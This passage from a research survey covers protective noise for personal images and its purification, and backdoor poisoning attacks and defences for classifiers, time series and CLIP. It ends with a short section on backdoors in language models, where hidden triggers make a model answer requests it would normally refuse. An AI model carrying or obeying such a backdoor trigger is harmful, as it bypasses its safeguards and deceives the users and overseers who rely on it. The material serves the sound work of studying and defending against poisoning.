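| Targeted adversarial noise | 7.9 | 90.7 | 9.1 | 76.5 |
| Neural tangent noise | 11.5 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| Simple shortcut patterns | 10.8 | 85.7 | 43.5 | 59.9 |
| Autoregressive noise | 12.1 | 91.6 | – | – |
| DeepConfuse | 15.8 | 89.4 | – | – |

Purification itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Models trained on purified CIFAR-10 photographs that had never carried protective noise reached 90.2 per cent accuracy. Against that baseline, several of the protections made no difference once the collector had purified the data. Robust noise on ImageNet was the most effective protection after purification, keeping accuracy at half its normal level.

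The diffusion model had been trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, which a collector facing protected data might not have. When Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated the test with a diffusion model trained on small ImageNet photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still between 83 and 91 per cent. In a face recognition test on WebFace, with a diffusion model trained on celebrity photographs, purification restored recognition for three of four protections. The exception was the simple shortcut patterns, which left visible blocks on the faces.

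They also proved that the random noise needed to bring a purified photograph close to the original grows with the size of the protective noise, and concluded that noise cannot be both invisible and protective. The proof doesn't establish this, because it only limits how far a purified photograph can be from the original. A network might still learn a small remaining pattern, and the ImageNet result for robust noise suggests that this can happen.

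In the same experiments, converting the CIFAR-10 photographs to greyscale restored accuracy to 92.1 per cent against the original error-minimizing noise, slightly more than diffusion-based purification did. Greyscale did much less against some of the other protections. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) describes another diffusion-based purification method, which also works for training without labels.

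Erfani worked with Bailey and Ma's group of collaborators on a paper claiming that personal data can be "unexploitable", and with Leckie's group on a rebuttal calling this an "illusion".

Once owners have published their data, they cannot improve its noise to resist these countermeasures. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that this gives the data collector a permanent advantage. The collector can keep old photographs until a method appears that defeats their noise, and faces change slowly enough for those photographs to remain useful. The noise on each photograph therefore has to withstand every future method.

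Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that add adversarial noise to face photographs. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against a face recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey failed against a version of CLIP adapted to faces, although CLIP had come out in the same month as LowKey. A collector who did not want to wait for a newer model could also run public photographs through the tools and train a model to resist their noise. The researchers did not test error-minimizing noise, but their argument about timing applies to any alteration an owner makes before publication. They concluded that people's only hope was legislation, and warned that such tools might persuade cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

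### How many photographs need protection

On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy stayed high until nearly all the data carried noise. A ResNet-18 still reached 93 per cent with 40 per cent of the photographs protected, and 87 per cent with 80 per cent protected. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the protected photographs contributed little in these tests, so the noise had still worked. That matters to an owner who objects to a company profiting from their data. But the noise will not keep an owner from being recognized if the network has enough clean examples of the same kind.

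Huang and colleagues added noise to all the bird photographs in CIFAR-10's training set and left the other classes clean. With class-wise noise, the trained network misclassified almost every test bird, and its accuracy on other classes hardly fell. People could get similar protection if every photograph of them carried noise, but few could arrange that, because friends, employers and newspapers also publish photographs of them, and older ones are already online. The face recognition study protected every training photograph of its 50 people, so it doesn't show how many clean ones would be enough to identify someone. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also assumed that users had altered all their photographs, and found that the protection still failed.

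Robust noise has the same problem. With 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 protected, Fu and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 88 per cent accuracy at a budget of 4 levels, compared with 79 per cent when they trained it on the unprotected images alone, so it was also learning from the protected images.

### Time series, captions and a guarantee

In *Unlearnable Examples for Time Series* (2024), Jiang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey extended the method to time series. Other researchers have adapted it to text, three-dimensional shapes and graphs.

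Making the noise takes more computing power than many users have, so they may have to send their private photographs to an outside service for protection. *T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025, without Erfani) avoids this by making the noise from a caption alone. Its generator turns the caption into noise that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and is trained so that CLIP matches any photograph carrying the noise to that caption. A model that later trains on such pairs can match the noise to the caption without learning what is in the photograph.

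Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-type models on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and measured how often the right caption was among a model's ten best guesses. T2UE cut this from 49 to 18 per cent, while error-minimizing noise made with access to the photographs cut it to 5.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, T2UE reduced a classifier's accuracy to between 10 and 14 per cent. The protection depends on the captions, however, and when a captioning program rewrote them, the noise made no difference to the top-ten caption score on one of three collections. Ma and colleagues tested T2UE against routine alterations such as Mixup, but not against adversarial training or purification, which had defeated the earlier noise.

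Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and their partners have tried to replace such tests with a guarantee. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) first found another weakness in error-minimizing noise. They took a network trained on protected CIFAR-10 and trained it a little further on 5 to 10 per cent of the clean photographs. Its accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, although its weights had barely changed.

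Their own method chooses noise that keeps accuracy low even when the network's weights change slightly. To calculate the guarantee, they train a reference network on the protected data, make 1,000 copies with random changes to the weights, and measure each copy's clean accuracy. The guaranteed limit is a high percentile of these accuracies. In one CIFAR-10 setting, it is roughly the 99.4th percentile, which is 13.7 per cent.

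The guarantee is that a network's clean accuracy will not exceed the limit, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, if its weights are drawn at random from around a point close to the reference network's weights. It does not cover networks with very different weights or another design. Trainers also do not draw weights at random, but look for ones that work well. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks separately on the protected data, found that their weights had similar distributions, and argued that ordinary training would usually stay within the guaranteed range. A determined collector can still train differently.

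CSIRO's press release (2025) describes a broader guarantee that holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts", and suggests using the method against deepfakes. It also calls the method "still theoretical". The experiments were on image classifiers, so they give no guarantee against the image generators that produce deepfakes.

Other groups have begun to work on generative models. Wu, Cheng and colleagues, in *MYOPIA*, use unlearnable face photographs against tools such as DreamBooth, which adapts an image generator to one person from a few pictures. *TextCloak* (2026) applies the idea to large language models. It protects instruction-following and reasoning text from unauthorized fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset). *MUGEN* (2026), a paper about graphs, lists another method for language models and one for models that handle both images and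 text.

Data is easier to protect from fine-tuning than from training on the whole web, because one owner may control most of the fine-tuning data. But a collector could still clean the data first, for example by having another language model paraphrase every document. Ma and colleagues had already noted that paraphrasing can disable protective phrases added to captions.

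## Finding backdoors hidden in training data

A backdoor attacker, unlike the owner of an unlearnable photograph, wants the resulting model to work well, because nobody keeps a model that performs badly. The attacker needs a high attack success rate, clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on unpoisoned data, and a trigger that nobody notices. These aims conflict, because a bold trigger is easier to learn but easier to see, and poisoning fewer images hides the attack better but may not teach the model to respond to the trigger.

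Adversarial examples involve only the inputs to a finished model, and error-minimizing noise involves only the training data. A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in an input. Between those steps, the attacker depends on someone else to train and deploy the model.

In the simplest attacks, the poisoned images also have wrong labels, so a person checking the data might catch them. Clean-label attacks avoid this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Most of the defences that Erfani and her collaborators have built therefore assume that poisoned examples are simpler or more isolated than clean ones, rather than relying on wrong labels.

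### The smallest part of an image that matters

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, a paper with Erfani and Bailey, introduced Cognitive Distillation. It searches for the smallest part of an image that still gets the same output from the model. Every pixel gets a mask value between 0 (replace it) and 1 (keep it), and the program looks for the mask *m* that minimizes

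‖ f(*x*) − f(*x*′) ‖ + α × (sum of *m*) + β × (roughness of *m*)

where *x*′ = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × a random colour.

The first term keeps the model's output the same, the second makes the mask small and the third makes it smooth. The program picks a new random colour at every step because, if it always used black, the mask would leave out black pixels, even those that belong to the trigger. After 100 steps, the defender adds up the mask values and flags the images with the lowest totals.

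Huang and colleagues found that the masks of poisoned images were small even when the trigger covered the whole picture, as it did in eight of the eleven attacks they first examined. They then cut these eight triggers down to the parts inside the masks, about 40 per cent of the image, and trained new models with the reduced triggers. The original triggers still worked on these models almost as well as before, which suggests that a model learns only as much of a trigger as the attack requires.

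The main tests covered twelve attacks, six network designs and three image collections, with 5 per cent of the images poisoned. Cognitive Distillation had an average AUC of 96.5 on training images, while the best of five rival methods averaged about 85. But it did poorly in some cases. For example, against a simple patch on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 96 or more on four network designs but only 74 on the fifth.

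AUC also makes a detector look better than it is when poisoned images are rare. If 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry a trigger, a detector that flags 5 per cent of the clean ones will discard 2,375 good images. On a stricter measure, which averages the share of flagged images that are poisoned, Cognitive Distillation scored 77 and the best competing method scored 52.

The method assumes that a backdoored model relies on few pixels, so an informed attacker would try to make it rely on many. Huang and colleagues tested such attacks. A patch had to be about as large as the main object in the picture to escape detection. Fainter triggers sometimes escaped, but they also worked less often. The researchers also let the attacker control the training and push the model to rely on the whole image. With triggers that change an image's style, this enlarged the masks, but attack success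 fell to 40 per cent or less. These results are much better than the 2018 LID detector achieved against attacks designed to evade it, although Huang's team designed both the defence and the attacks on it.

Small masks can also reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 facial attributes on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and looked at the 0.5 per cent of images with the smallest masks for each attribute. For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup were far more common in these images than in the whole collection, which matches a bias other researchers had already reported.

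### Choosing what to train on

Cognitive Distillation needs a model that has already learned the backdoor. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *COLLIDER*, tried to keep the model from learning it at all, by training only on a coreset of examples that look trustworthy. At the start of each pass through the data, the program selects a subset S from each class by minimizing

Σ (all *i*) min (*j* in S) [ *d*ᵢⱼ + λ × LID(*x*ⱼ) ]

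where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of examples *i* and *j*. The coreset method for adversarial training tried to match the sum of all the gradients. This one favours examples whose gradients lie near the centre of a cluster, because clean images tend to pull the weights in similar directions and poisoned ones are more scattered.

That difference fades after the first few passes, so the program also uses LID. Dolatabadi and colleagues expected a trigger to raise an image's LID, as adversarial changes tend to, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 matched this. From the 30th or 50th pass, depending on the attack, the program gives priority to examples with low LID and permanently removes those whose LID stays highest. It estimates LID from neighbours of the same class. Dolatabadi and colleagues thank Houle for comments on this part.

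The table gives attack success rate and then clean accuracy, both in per cent, with a tenth of the target class poisoned (about 500 images on CIFAR-10). The second and third attacks leave the labels correct.

| Training | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Patch with correct labels, CIFAR-10 | Faint stripes, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.5 | 77.4 / 95.8 |
| Coreset, gradients only | 74.9 / 84.9 | 7.8 / 83.9 | 24.3 / 92.3 |
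| COLLIDER | 4.8 / 80.7 | 5.2 / 82.1 | 6.2 / 89.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 1.2 / 92.1 | 0.5 / 92.2 | 77.3 / 95.4 |

LID made the largest difference against the simple patch. Selection by gradients alone gave very different results from run to run, and adding LID made the defence reliable. Both versions filtered out nearly the same share of poisoned images, so the few that remain have a large effect. LID hardly helped against WaNet, an attack that warps the image imperceptibly, lowering attack success from 5.7 to 4.3 per cent. On twelve classes of ImageNet, with 40 per cent of the target class poisoned, COLLIDER reduced attack success only from 49 to 19 per cent.

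COLLIDER lost more than ten points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 because the model trained on only 30 per cent of the data, though Dolatabadi and colleagues call the loss slight. Spectral Signatures, an older method that removes suspicious examples and trains again, kept nearly all the accuracy and beat COLLIDER on two of the three attacks, but did nothing against the stripes. COLLIDER took about 22 per cent less time because it trains only once. It relies on clean examples clustering together and having lower LID than poisoned ones.

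### Hiding a trigger in a time series

A trigger is harder to hide in a time series than in a photograph. A heartbeat recording, for example, may be short and have only one value at each moment, so a fixed pattern stands out as a spike or a flat stretch. Jiang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey found that fixed patterns borrowed from image attacks also worked poorly, with success rates of roughly 42 to 62 per cent across 13 datasets.

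Jiang and colleagues' generative attack adapts the trigger to each series, changing the signal by an average of only about 2 per cent of its range. When the attacker also controlled the training, the attack succeeded every time in 19 of 39 tests and averaged 98 per cent success in the rest. When the attacker could only poison a tenth of the training data, the attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean data fell by about five points, which a careful user might notice. Three defences designed for images lowered the attack's success rates by about nine points at most.

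Jiang, Ma and colleagues, again including Erfani and Bailey, then worked on the defence in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024). They built on a finding by Yige Li, Ma and others that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Their method attaches a small second classifier to the network's early layers. This classifier can learn a simple trigger but not the real task. After two passes through the data, the method withholds from the main classifier the 20 per cent of examples whose loss has dropped fastest. It relabels the most suspicious 1 per cent using the main classifier's output, then trains the main classifier on the relabelled examples. The defender discards the second classifier when training ends.

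On CIFAR-10 this cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 98.6 to 5.8 per cent, with clean accuracy slightly above that of the undefended models. On three time-series collections the average success rates were between 3 and 7 per cent. Jiang's own attack was the hardest time-series attack to stop, succeeding 9 to 17 per cent of the time.

The defence assumes that less than a fifth of the data is poisoned and that the model learns the trigger quickly. Jiang and colleagues saw attack success rise noticeably even when fewer than five poisoned examples got into the clean set. *TimeGuard* (2026), which cites both of Jiang's papers, is about defending models that forecast time series.

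### Poisoned pictures in web data

To backdoor an ordinary image classifier, an attacker usually has to poison 1 to 10 per cent of its training data, but for CLIP 0.01 per cent can be enough. Huge collections of captioned pictures are often shared only as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and change what its addresses on the list lead to.

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang and Erfani, with Bailey, Ma and Yige Li, looked for a way to clean such collections. They worked with the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a web collection, so 0.01 per cent of their data is about 230 pictures.

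The low poisoning rate helps the attacker hide, but it also makes the poisoned pictures easier to detect. CLIP places pictures that share a trigger close together and far from everything else. The detector compares each picture with a random batch of about a thousand others. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, a poisoned picture has a 90 per cent chance of being the only poisoned one in its batch, in which case all its neighbours are clean and distant.

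The simplest detector measures the distance from a picture to its *k*th nearest neighbour, with *k* set to 16 in the example that Huang and colleagues illustrate. A more elaborate one, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), also allows for how crowded the surroundings are:

DAO(*q*) = average over the *k* neighbours *o* of ( *d*ₖ(*q*) / *d*ₖ(*o*) )^LID(*o*)

Here *d*ₖ is the distance to the *k*th neighbour. A score above 1 suggests that *q* lies in a sparser spot than its neighbours. The table gives AUC for some of the attacks, on an older network design (ResNet-50) and a newer one (a vision transformer).

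| Attack | Network | Cognitive Distillation | LID alone | Distance | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Patch, true captions | ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Blended-in picture | ResNet-50 | 99.6 | 54.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Patch | Transformer | 8.4 | 45.4 | 98.5 | 95.3 |
| Blended-in picture | Transformer | 96.4 | 12.9 | 99.7 | 84.5 |
| Three triggers, several targets | Transformer | 51.7 | 77.9 | 78.3 | 86.8 |

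Plain distance did about as well as DAO on ResNet-50 and often better on the transformer. A version of DAO without LID also matched or slightly beat the full version in most tests. The detectors' success therefore doesn't come from LID, although LID gives DAO a better theoretical basis. Since detection was more reliable on ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues suggest using that network to clean the data and then training any model on the result.

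Scanning the collection took 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, compared with 11 hours for Cognitive Distillation. But the defender has to train a CLIP model on the suspect data before the scan, which took about 100 processor-hours, and then train another on the data that remains after filtering. When Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10 per cent of the pairs and retrained, attack success fell below 1 per cent for most triggers and clean accuracy hardly changed. Much of what they removed was probably junk, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available.

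They also scanned CC3M without poisoning it. The top-ranked pictures included near-identical ones of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, about 0.03 per cent of the collection and three times the rate that is enough for a deliberate attack. Huang and colleagues then searched their own model for a pattern that would act as a trigger for the cake, and found one that worked on 92 per cent of ImageNet test pictures. The same search on a public OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger web collection, found a pattern that worked on 99 per cent.

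They take this as confirmation of an unintended backdoor. The repeated pictures make that plausible, but the success rates are weaker evidence than they look, because this kind of search can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor. *X-Transfer* had already shown that a single perturbation can fool many CLIP models.

### When poisoned examples do not stand out

The transformer results don't fit the idea that poisoned examples look simpler or have higher LID. An AUC far below 50 means that poisoned and clean examples differ in the opposite direction from the one predicted. With the patch, poisoned pictures usually needed larger masks than clean ones, and with the blended-in picture they usually had lower LID. CLIP learns from captions rather than class labels, so this doesn't overturn the earlier results on classifiers, but neither small masks nor high LID is a general property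 of backdoors.

Isolation was more reliable in these tests, though it depends partly on poisoned pictures being rare. As the poisoning rate rises, each poisoned picture has more poisoned pictures near it, and the distances to its neighbours shrink sharply. Huang and colleagues still report that their detectors worked at poisoning rates of up to 10 per cent.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. Many defences look for one suspicious shortcut to one target class, but no class stands out if triggers lead to every class. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024), including Huang and Ma but not Erfani, poisoned CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet with up to ten kinds of trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the triggers largely coexisted in the same model. When attackers poisoned the data one after another, some triggers overwrote earlier ones, and sometimes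 one trigger activated another's backdoor.

Li and colleagues tested four methods for detecting backdoors and four for removing them. The detectors had some success when all the triggers led to one class but did poorly when they led to many, and none accurately identified the targets. No removal method fully eliminated any of the ten triggers. These results are a serious problem for defences that inspect a finished model, but they matter less for methods that check pictures one at a time. The CLIP detectors still scored close to 99 on ResNet-50 against three triggers with several targets, though they did noticeably worse on the transformer, as the table shows.

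Defences also tend to look good because of how researchers test them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. About 58 per cent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only nine reported how well hidden the attack was.

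The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defences. On the full ImageNet, only Metasift stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or badly reduced the model's accuracy. Spectral Signatures, which had looked strong in the comparison with COLLIDER, often kept accuracy high but left the backdoor working.

Neither Cognitive Distillation nor COLLIDER was among the 16, but the review's criticisms apply to both. Most of the evidence for each comes from CIFAR-10 or similarly small images. Cognitive Distillation's ImageNet tests used 200 classes, and COLLIDER's used 12. Cognitive Distillation does better on adaptive attackers than many of the defences in the review. The CLIP study comes closest to realistic scale, though its models classified only about 17 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly.

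Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie proposed a more general alternative to this patchwork of defences in *Be Persistent* (2024). They argued that many failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts and may therefore have a common solution. They suggested looking for shortcuts with persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that describes a shape by the pieces and loops that persist at increasingly coarse scales. They applied it to the pattern of activity inside a network, with unlearnable examples and biased decisions as test cases. The paper is more a research plan than a working defence, and its two test cases cannot establish that the same method would also catch backdoors.

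### Backdoors in language models

In a language model, the trigger can be an ordinary phrase, and the hidden behaviour can be almost anything the model can write, such as an answer to a request it would normally refuse. Attack success is harder to measure without a fixed list of classes. BackdoorLLM, by Yige Li, Huang, Ma and others, without Erfani, gives researchers a shared set of attacks and defences to compare. The attacks include poisoning training text, altering weights, manipulating internal activations and hijacking step-by-step reasoning. BackdoorLLM won a prize in the SafeBench competition in 2025.

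Two more benchmarks followed in 2026. BackdoorVLM covers models that handle both images and text, and Backdoor4Good covers beneficial uses of hidden triggers.
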